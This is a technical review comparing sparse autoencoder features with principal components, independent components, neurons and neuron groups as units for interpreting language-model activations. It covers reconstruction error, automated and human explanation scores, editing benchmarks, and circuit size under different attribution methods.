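They call the number of bits needed to specify the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation, and they know of no principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is. This affects how the methods rank, because two units that take the same number of activation bits can leave very different amounts of computation to explain. An SAE feature on the MLP output may take few bits to name, but its activation depends on thousands of neurons. A neuron takes about as many bits to name, and one row of the input weights (two in a gated model like Gemma) is enough to compute it from the block's input.

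## Do sparse autoencoders beat principal components?

PCA is a strong rival on reconstruction because it has the lowest squared error of any description that uses the same $k$ directions for every token. To see why, let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, and let $P$ be the projection onto any $k$-dimensional subspace. The squared error is $\text{tr}(C) - \text{tr}(PC)$, and $\text{tr}(PC)$ cannot exceed the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues. The first $k$ components reach that limit, so the smallest possible reconstruction error is

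$$\frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} .$$

With the same number of coefficients, an SAE can beat PCA only by using different directions for different tokens. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, and each token's vector lies along one of 100 perpendicular directions, picked at random, with strength $+1$ or $-1$. The variance is then the same in every direction, so ten principal components recover only 10% of it. A code that specifies the direction and sign rebuilds the vector exactly from one coefficient. PCA can't find the 100 directions, because it ranks axes by variance and every axis has the same variance here.

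### Reconstruction at nearly equal cost

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan, comes closest to a matched test on real activations. It compares three descriptions of the residual stream halfway through nine language models. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for every token, and adaptive PCA picks the 64 largest on each token. The SAE is a TopK model with 64 active features and four times as many features as the stream has dimensions.

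Delisle and Tan had to treat the first principal component separately. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, and these put most of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component alone explains 99.89% of the variance, while the SAE with 64 features explains 99.96%, so one principal component looks almost as good as the whole SAE when judged by total variance. Delisle and Tan therefore also measured the error in the remaining directions, shown in the last three columns.

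| Model | Variance along first component | Error of fixed PCA | Error of adaptive PCA | Error of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 66% | 53% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 59% | 47% | 32% |
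| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 52% | 44% | 21% |

The SAE has the lowest error in every model, between 39% and 67% of adaptive PCA's. The two methods also use nearly the same number of bits. By the simple formula, the SAE's code is about 5% longer. It needs two more bits to identify each unit because its dictionary is four times as large, but it doesn't need a bit for the sign.

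The comparison with fixed PCA is less fair. For Gemma-2-2B, 64 SAE features take as many bits to describe as about 160 fixed components, but Delisle and Tan gave PCA only 64 components beyond the first. They also tested only one active count at one depth, and they measured the effect on the model's predictions for SAEs but not for PCA.

Delisle and Tan got their best description by combining PCA with an SAE. They removed the first principal component from the activations, trained an SAE on what was left, and added the component back to the SAE's output. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cut the SAE's error outside the first component by 34% and the damage to the model's predictions by 44%. In the other models the error fell by only 1% to 5%. An ordinary SAE has to represent the first component with its own features, and in Qwen about 27 of the 64 active features on a typical token point partly along it,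 whereas PCA needs only one coefficient. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 active features to make room for that coefficient, they kept between 68% and 99% of the improvement in the four models they tested.

### The first comparison of legibility

Low error doesn't make units easy to explain. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues ran the first broad test of how easy they are to explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared sparse autoencoder features with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. The test used 150 units per method from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a model with six layers and 512 dimensions.

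Independent component analysis (ICA) also looks for a set of axes, but it doesn't use variance to choose them. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then rotates the axes until the activations along each are as far as possible from a bell curve. A sum of many unrelated signals tends towards a bell curve, whereas a concept that is usually absent produces many values near zero and a few large ones. ICA would therefore find the 100 directions in the example above.

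Explanations were scored by simulation. GPT-4 explained each unit from five text fragments on which the unit fired strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to simulate the unit's activations on ten others, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between simulated and actual activations. SAE features scored far higher than every rival in the early layers, but ICA was about as good by layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the scoring method may miss what later features do, since their effect on the output often explains them better than the text that activates them.

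PCA ranks directions by variance, which seems to have little to do with legibility, and this helps to explain why it did badly. Among the SAE features, the variance of a feature's activations had almost no correlation with its score (0.02), while measures of how lopsided or heavy-tailed the activations were had correlations of roughly 0.2. The SAE's lead also did not depend on having more directions than PCA, because dictionaries with fewer features than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

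### Does scoring handicap dense, signed components?

The comparison may have been unfair to PCA because principal components are dense (almost never zero) and signed, and a negative coefficient may mean something quite different from a positive one. Cunningham and colleagues counted a component as active for every token on one side of a plane through the origin, or about half of all tokens, so an explanation had to account for much more.

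They tested whether density explained the gap by letting only $K$ components be active on each token, where $K$ was the average number of active features in an SAE at the same layer. This closed at most a small part of the gap for both PCA and ICA, so density is not the main reason the SAE scored higher in this experiment.

The sign is probably not the reason either. If $v$ is a principal component, so is $-v$, and the algorithm returns one of them arbitrarily. Scoring only the positive side of each component is therefore like sampling at random from all the positive and negative sides, which shouldn't lower the average score. Reconstruction needs both sides, so discarding the negative one would harm it, but Delisle and Tan's adaptive PCA keeps the signs and still has the higher error.

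*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, does not control for density. It fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated every component as a feature, so the number of active features is close to the full number of dimensions (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B) and reconstruction is perfect. SAEs scored much higher than PCA on auto-interpretation, though this could partly reflect the difference in density. SAEs also did better on sparse probing, and their lead grew as the number of units the classifier could use rose from one to five.

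Both tests also measure only when a unit fires. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shuffled an SAE's decoder directions and found that its *SAEBench* scores on these tests stayed within the normal variation between runs. An SAE could therefore beat PCA on these tests even if its decoder were useless.

### Changing one name in a sentence

Causal tests use the decoder, because they edit activations along a unit's direction and observe what the model does. Cunningham and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on this base sentence and on a target sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, and then copied the values of selected features from the target run into the base run at layer 11. If $x$ is the base activation, $c_j$ and $\bar{c}_j$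 are the base and target values of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is its direction, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,d_j .$$

An automated search, run separately for each method, determined the order for adding features to the set $F$. The score was the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and those for the target sentence.

Bringing the predictions to a given distance from the target took fewer edits and smaller changes to the activations with SAE features than with principal components. These results are reported as curves, without counts. A dictionary trained in the same way but without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage depends on the penalty.

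The SAE cannot bring the divergence all the way to zero, however. Let $t$ be the target activation, and let hats mark the SAE's reconstructions. Copying every feature gives

$$x' = \hat{t} + (x - \hat{x}) ,$$

so the part of the base activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. A stronger sparsity penalty makes that part larger, which is why the sparser dictionaries levelled off further from the target. Copying all 1,024 principal components at every position reproduces the target activation exactly, and with it the target predictions. The SAE is therefore better for a small number of edits, while PCA must eventually overtake it. The SAEs of 2023 left out a good deal. Replacing layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, the exponential of its cross-entropy loss, from 25 to 40.

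### Separating the attributes of a city

Editing one fact is harder if related facts must stay the same. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether a method can change, for example, the continent that a model assigns to Paris without changing the language. They copy the activations of the chosen units from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The cause score is how often the intended attribute changes to Tokyo's value, and the isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

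The model was Llama2-7B. For each attribute, a linear classifier with a sparsity penalty selected the relevant principal components or SAE features. The table gives the final scores.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Best supervised method | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE's lead of eight or nine points is less impressive than it looks, because its average score is roughly what an edit that changed nothing would get. The model answered about 95% of the prompts correctly, so such an edit would have an isolation score of about 95% and a cause score near zero, for an average of about 48%.

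On new cities, the SAE averaged 82% for isolation and 24% for cause, while PCA averaged 35% and 42%. SAE features made the intended change to the language attribute only 5% of the time. PCA edits tended to change too much. PCA usually scored best with the largest set of components that Huang and colleagues tried, so its edits had much the same effect as swapping the whole vector. Neither method separated the attributes well, and the two did not edit the same number of units.

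Choosing features better raises the SAE's score considerably. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a learned mask that selects which features to copy, and trained it directly on the cause and isolation goals. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports scores of 65.5% for cause and 73.6% for isolation with this procedure, using an SAE of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public SAE collection. These scores are far better than those from changing nothing, but the model and the set of attributes differ from those in the original test.

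A learned mask may help other representations as much as it helps SAEs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, applies the same kind of mask to principal components, SAE features and the plain coordinates of the residual stream. Neither PCA nor SAE features generally improved on the plain coordinates, and PCA did very poorly on one task, answering multiple-choice questions. The SAE's advantage in *RAVEL* may therefore depend on how the experimenters selected the units.

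*From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces an unsupervised method that describes activations by regions, each with its own local geometry. The method beat both PCA and SAEs by 3 to 16 points on the part of *MIB* that uses *RAVEL*. On this test, at least, neither PCA nor SAEs are close to the best an unsupervised method can do.

### Independent components as a stronger rival

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 include PCA as a baseline, and some that do give it extra information. *AxBench* (2025), for example, gives PCA labelled examples of each concept, so it is not a fair comparison with an SAE trained without labels.

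In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that earlier work underestimated ICA, partly because the 2023 comparison used a standard implementation that works poorly on language-model activations. Cunningham and colleagues had also fitted ICA to less data than the SAEs, about 4 million activations, because it converged slowly. When Liu and Han ran the usual algorithm on a million activations from GPT-2 small, it converged on only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to the same length, and accepting a fit once 95% of the components had settled, raised the number to 10.

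With these changes, ICA consistently beat PCA on sparse probing and was competitive with public SAEs in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Liu and Han also deleted the units most relevant to one class of text and checked whether only the classifier for that class lost accuracy. ICA did better than the public SAEs on this test when they deleted a small or moderate number of units.

ICA has at most as many components as the activations have dimensions, and it starts from the same variance-equalised data that PCA can provide, so its advantage over PCA comes from its choice of axes. This suggests that much of the SAE's lead over PCA in finding concepts comes from looking for sparse directions instead of high-variance ones, which doesn't require a dictionary of 16,000 features. The larger dictionary may still matter for reconstruction, but Liu and Han did not compare ICA with SAEs on reconstruction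 at equal description cost.

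## Are sparse autoencoder features easier to explain than neurons?

Neurons come closer than principal components to being as easy to explain as SAE features, because the hidden layer of an MLP block has a privileged basis. The first studies found SAE features much easier to explain than neurons. Later work found that most of this difference can disappear when researchers consider only a neuron's strongest activations, but leaving out the rest removes most of the layer's output.

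### Random features against random neurons

Bricken and colleagues (2023) had a person score features and neurons from a one-layer transformer without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, using SAEs trained on the residual stream halfway through the network.

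The stream at that point contains the output of every earlier MLP block, so an SAE feature could be a copy of some earlier neuron. To check, Templeton and colleagues randomly sampled features from an SAE with about a million features and correlated each one's activations with those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower. When they looked at what the best-matching neurons responded to, they found almost no resemblance to the features.

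They then compared how easy the features and neurons were to interpret in three ways. They inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Next, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. Finally, it rated how well a unit's explanation matched the text on which the unit fired, on a scale from 0 to 3. The features did significantly better on both automated tests, but Templeton and colleagues only plot the gap and don't give its size.

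This comparison did not control for how often the units fire. Fewer than 300 of the million features were active on an average token, so the average feature fired on less than one token in 3,000. Neurons and principal components are nonzero on nearly every token, so their explanations have to cover far more text.

### Keeping only the most active neurons

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced detection and fuzzing, controlled for this by keeping only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per unit. The activating excerpts were drawn evenly across activation strengths. The table gives median scores.

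| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the residual stream, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the MLP output, 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
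| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Baseline | Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The smaller Gemma SAE gives the fairest comparison. It has about 16,000 features, and in most layers between 30 and 60 of them are active on a token. Each MLP block in the model has 14,336 neurons, so the top 32 take a similar number of bits to describe, and the average neuron kept fires about as often as the average feature. The neurons still score 11 points lower on both tests, so the SAE's lead doesn't come only from its features firing less often. In Llama, the neurons' scores are barely above those of random explanations. But Paulo and colleagues did not measure how much of the layer's output the top 32 neurons recover, so the reconstruction errors may have differed even though the description lengths were roughly equal.

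### The same benchmark for neurons and SAEs

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) came to almost the opposite conclusion, partly from the same model. They evaluated neurons on *SAEBench* by treating the MLP block as an SAE. One version used every neuron, and another used only the ten with the largest absolute activations on each token. Rescaling the neurons by the lengths of their output vectors made hardly any difference.

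They compared these with public SAEs trained on the MLP output and, where available, public transcoders. They tested all layers of five models. The table shows layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, where the SAE and the transcoder each have about 16,000 features. The last column is for a network with random weights, with all its neurons kept.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random network |
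|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

On auto-interpretation, the SAE scores seven points higher than the full set of neurons but only one point higher than the top ten. The middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B is similar, with 0.817 for the SAE, 0.751 for all neurons and 0.807 for the top ten. In both models, keeping only ten neurons removes about 85% of the SAE's lead. The margins of error are wide, at about ±0.27 for each score, so a one-point lead in a single layer is weak evidence of a real difference. But Ye and colleagues found that the SAEs were consistently slightly ahead,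 which is better evidence that a small difference exists.

Neurons have lower absorption scores than SAE features, which Ye and colleagues take to mean that neurons are less redundant. But the random network also has a lower absorption score than the SAE, so a low score alone doesn't show that a set of units is good.

The SAE has its largest proportional lead on the last measure, where it scores about four times as high as the neurons. For this measure, the experimenter trains a classifier on data in which two properties, such as gender and profession, are correlated. They then switch off the 20 units most closely tied to the unwanted property and measure how much the classifier's accuracy recovers on balanced data. Ye and colleagues treat this result with caution because the scores can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units are switched off.

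They put more weight on *RAVEL*, but in this layer every method scored at least 94% for isolation and at most 1.2% for cause. An edit that changed nothing would score about the same, so these results give little reason to prefer any unit over the others.

### Why the two studies disagree

For Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues found that the most active neurons were almost impossible to explain, while Ye and colleagues found them nearly as easy to explain as SAE features. Ye and colleagues kept fewer neurons, but this probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because going from 256 neurons to 32 raised Paulo and colleagues' scores by at most three points.

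The choice of excerpts is a more likely reason. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the *SAEBench* test uses 14 sequences for each unit. Two contain the unit's strongest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The test therefore mostly measures whether an explanation fits a unit's strongest activations. In the test by Paulo and colleagues, nine in ten of the activating excerpts come from below the top tenth of activations.

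In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons do about as well as transcoder features in a sort evaluation of their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples come from the whole activation range. This pattern would account for both results.

SAE features also become harder to explain at lower activation strengths, though less so. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only the strongest excerpts for one feature, it produced an explanation about a buffer that separates or protects things. Excerpts from the whole range showed that the feature also fires on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. The narrow explanation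 scored 0.80 on fuzzing and the broader one 0.95, a difference that a test using only the strongest excerpts would not have revealed.

The two tests also have different baselines. *SAEBench* reports plain accuracy, which *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns can be misleading because most units are inactive far more often than active. If the ten random sequences are all inactive, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time, only seven points below the Gemma SAE. Ye and colleagues describe the test as having just two active sequences out of 14, in which case the same scorer would get 86%, higher than any unit in their table. On either description, useless explanations can score well, so a one-point gap in accuracy could correspond to a larger gap in how informative the explanations are. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers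 of active and inactive excerpts.

### What the cut removes

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to recipes and weakly to many other things. No short explanation covers all of its activations. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token sets this neuron to zero on most text unrelated to recipes, because other neurons are more active there. "Recipes" is then a good description of its remaining activations. In the Gemma layer, 98% of neurons were in the top ten at least once in 4 million tokens, so this rule removes few neurons entirely.

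The network still uses the activations that the cut removes. In the Gemma layer, the top ten neurons recover 16% of the variance in the MLP output, compared with 70% for the SAE. In Llama, they recover 24%, compared with 59%. In sparse probing, the top ten neurons do worse than the full set of neurons in the random network, so the weaker activations must carry a good deal of information about the text.

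These comparisons were not made at equal description cost. The public Gemma SAEs use close to 100 active features per token, which take about 2,100 bits by the simple formula, with 7 bits for each strength. Ten neurons take about 210 bits, including their signs. Having only a tenth of the bits puts the neurons at a disadvantage on reconstruction but probably makes them easier to explain. A neuron in the top-ten version fires on about one token in 920 on average, compared with one in 164 for an SAE feature, so its explanation has less to cover.

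A fairer test would keep about 100 neurons. When Ye and colleagues kept more neurons, sparse probing improved and auto-interpretation got worse. The auto-interpretation score at 100 neurons would therefore probably fall between the 0.772 of the top ten and the 0.710 of the full set. The SAE's lead at equal description cost is then likely to be between one and seven points, on a test that mostly uses strong activations.

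Even if single neurons are easy to explain, a prediction may depend on a great many of them. Arora and colleagues argue for using neurons but acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Human ratings

Ye and colleagues also compared units by hand, drawing 50 at random from each of four sets in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. An annotator saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing which set the unit came from. The annotator called a unit superficial if it responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and conceptual if it responded to something broader such as a topic.

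| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The SAE and the transcoder had nearly the same number of conceptual units, but the samples are too small to rule out a real difference. Nine out of 50 is compatible with a true share between about 10% and 31%. The annotator could explain clearly more transcoder units (27) than SAE units (15), though most of the 27 were superficial.

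The only annotator was one of the paper's authors. Hiding where the units came from reduces the risk of bias, but a second annotator might have divided them differently between "conceptual" and "no clear pattern". The annotator also saw only the strongest activations, where neurons seem to do best.

In a second task, the annotator tried to guess which set each unit came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The annotator correctly identified 86% of the units from the full set of neurons, but 28% of those from the top ten, 13% of the SAE features and 18% of the transcoder features. They recognised neurons from the full set by their small and highly variable activations rather than by the concepts they responded to.

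The methods scored alike even though they had found mostly different units. Ye and colleagues compared the directions that the neurons and the transcoder features write to. Two-thirds of the 16,384 transcoder features had no neuron with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, and only 527 had one above 0.9. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts, or it may have produced features that the network doesn't use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which, and they point out that SAEs trained on random networks also yield features that people can explain.

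The annotator found no clear pattern in 70% of the SAE features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, got a more favourable result with a different task. They showed people four excerpts on which a feature fired and one on which it did not, and asked them to pick the odd one out. On 56 features from a model with 135 million parameters, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Only one feature in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy rose to 78% on the strongest activations. People can evidently recognise a pattern in many features even if they might struggle to name it. Here too the annotators were the authors, and they did not test neurons.

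*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares SAEs with a model's own units without using annotators or written explanations. For each of a set of concepts, such as parts of speech, it finds the 80 units with the highest average activation and counts how many also appear on another concept's list. The shared proportion was about 38% in the original model and 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. This supports the view that SAE features are more specific, but part of the drop may be due to the size of the dictionary, because lists drawn at random from a larger set also overlap less.

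### Groups of neurons

A concept may correspond to a group of neurons that fire together, even if none of them is easy to explain alone. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups with a method called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the hidden vector $h$ on $n$ tokens, stack these vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$, and look for two smaller matrices such that

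$$H \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0 .$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ defines a group of neurons by how much each neuron contributes. The method keeps only the largest entries in each column, so most neurons are absent from any one group. The matrix $Y$ gives the strength of each group on each token. Because strengths can't be negative, groups can only add to one another, which tends to produce separate, recognisable parts. Multiplying a column of $Z$ by the down projection gives the direction that the group writes to the residual stream.

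GPT-4o-mini described each group from the text that activated it most, then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. Each group's legibility score was how much more strongly it responded to the fitting sentences than to the neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. The groups' scores were comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of large public SAEs trained on the MLP output. They were also better than those of SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same text.

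The groups did better still at steering, which means amplifying a unit while the model writes and checking whether the text moves towards the unit's concept. Shafran and colleagues tried each unit at seven strengths and in both directions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the text for the concept and for fluency. The groups beat the SAEs in every tested layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They often matched or beat a supervised method, which uses the average difference between activations on text with and without the concept.

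An experiment on GPT-2 Large suggests why single neurons can be hard to explain. The groups of neurons for the seven days of the week shared a core, and each group also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 logits (the units of its raw next-token scores). Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 logits and lowered the scores for the other six days. A core neuron would look polysemantic to someone expecting it to stand for one day, but it has a clear role when considered together with the Sunday neurons.

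Shafran and colleagues' comparison with SAEs has two weaknesses. First, for steering, they compared 100 groups with 100 features drawn at random from SAEs with many thousands. A small set of groups is likely to capture broad, common concepts, which may be easier to describe and steer towards than the narrow ones in a large SAE. Second, they tested at most 400 groups at a time and did not compare reconstruction at equal description cost. The groups may become harder to explain once there are enough of them to recover as much of the MLP output as an SAE does.

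## Do neuron circuits need more parts than sparse autoencoder circuits?

Early work suggested that accounting for a prediction takes far more neurons than SAE features. Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that most of this difference came from which of a model's internal values researchers had treated as neurons, and the rest from how they had searched for the important neurons.

### Faithfulness, completeness and circuit size

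A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that accounts for the network's behaviour on some task. Its nodes are units, and its edges are the influences of one unit on another. The same unit on two tokens counts as two nodes. To test a circuit, researchers run the network with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value over a dataset, a procedure called mean ablation.

Let $m$ be a measure of how well the network does the task. Write $m(M)$ for its average value in the full network $M$, $m(C)$ for its value when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(\bar{C})$ for its value when only the rest is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every node is fixed. Then

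$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness matters because a network may compute the same thing in two places. A circuit containing only one of those places could be perfectly faithful even though the network can do the task without that circuit.

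Researchers rank the nodes by their estimated effect on $m$, keep the top $k$, and plot faithfulness against $k$, which is another version of the plot of accuracy against description cost. A kind of unit is on the frontier if no other kind reaches the same faithfulness with fewer nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses circuit size as its measure of interpretability.

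In the main comparison below, counting nodes is close to counting bits because neurons and SAE features take similar numbers of bits to name. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so naming one neuron on a given token takes about 18.8 bits. Naming one feature takes 20 bits if the SAE at each layer has 32,768 features.

### The early advantage of SAE features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied subject-verb agreement, in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They used four templates to build pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

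| Template | Example prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

In Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. Removing a few features destroyed the model's ability to do the task, but doing the same damage with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

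The features were also more useful than neurons for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They reviewed the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 neurons raised it to only 42%, even though the researchers had used labelled data to choose the neurons most responsible for the reliance on gender.

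However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of the vectors they studied, whether or not it followed a nonlinearity. Their neurons were coordinates of the residual stream and of attention and MLP outputs, none of which has a privileged basis by design. The SAE circuits also benefited from error nodes, each of which counts as one node but holds everything an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that these nodes are not fairly comparable to neurons, and found that the SAE circuits performed much worse without the error nodes in the residual stream.

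### Reading neurons before the down projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of prompts per template for finding circuits and 40 for testing them. They compared several sets of coordinates with public SAEs. Circuits built from neurons in the hidden vector $h$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the MLP output $y$. Circuits built from SAE features needed somewhat fewer nodes than the neuron circuits.

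The down projection explains how this can happen. If $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to $y$, and $w_i$ is the column of $W_{\text{out}}$ for neuron $i$, a small change in the block's output has the effect

$$g \cdot \Delta y = \sum_j g_j\,\Delta y_j = \sum_i (g \cdot w_i)\,\Delta h_i .$$

The sum over neurons and the sum over output coordinates have the same total but divide it differently. Suppose only one neuron in the block responds to whether the subject is singular or plural. The sum over neurons then has one nonzero term, while the sum over output coordinates can have 4,096, because the neuron's column generally has a nonzero entry in every coordinate. A circuit made of output coordinates would need a large share of them to recover that neuron's effect.

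The measured effects fit this account. Arora and colleagues found that estimated effects varied more widely across neurons than across the other coordinates, with more extreme values, so a few top-ranked neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The important neurons were also spread fairly evenly through the network, while the important MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

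### From integrated gradients to RelP

Switching off every node in turn would take one run of the network per node, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Integrated gradients, the method used in both studies so far, moves a node $v$ in $n$ steps from its value on the twin prompt $x'$ to its value on the original prompt $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x') .$$

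With ten steps, this takes ten backward passes through the network, and the estimate can still be noisy in deep models. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed a method, relevance patching, that needs only one:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v} .$$

Here $m_{\text{lin}}$ comes from a simplified copy of the network that gives the same output on $x$. The copy holds three quantities fixed at their values on $x$: the attention weights, the factor by which each normalisation layer rescales its input, and the factor by which the nonlinearity scales each number.

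Normalisation shows why this helps. A normalisation layer divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the input leaves the output $f$ unchanged. It follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions that

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0 .$$

If we credit each input coordinate with its value times its gradient, the credits cancel out, even though the output depends entirely on the input. If we hold the rescaling factor constant, the layer is linear and the credits add up to the output.

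Gated MLP blocks, such as those in Llama, have the opposite problem. With the nonlinearity's factor held constant, $h$ is a product of two linear functions of $x$. Doubling $x$ therefore quadruples $h$, and the credits add up to $2h$. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication so that the credit along a path doesn't double at every gated block.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the measured effects of swapping activations between prompts in 100 pairs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for plain gradients and 0.956 for RelP. They did not include integrated gradients in this check.

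With RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness using about 200 neurons, out of more than two million candidates for a five-token prompt. This closed the remaining gap with SAEs. RelP only slightly improved circuits from SAEs on the MLP output and did not improve those from SAEs on the residual stream.

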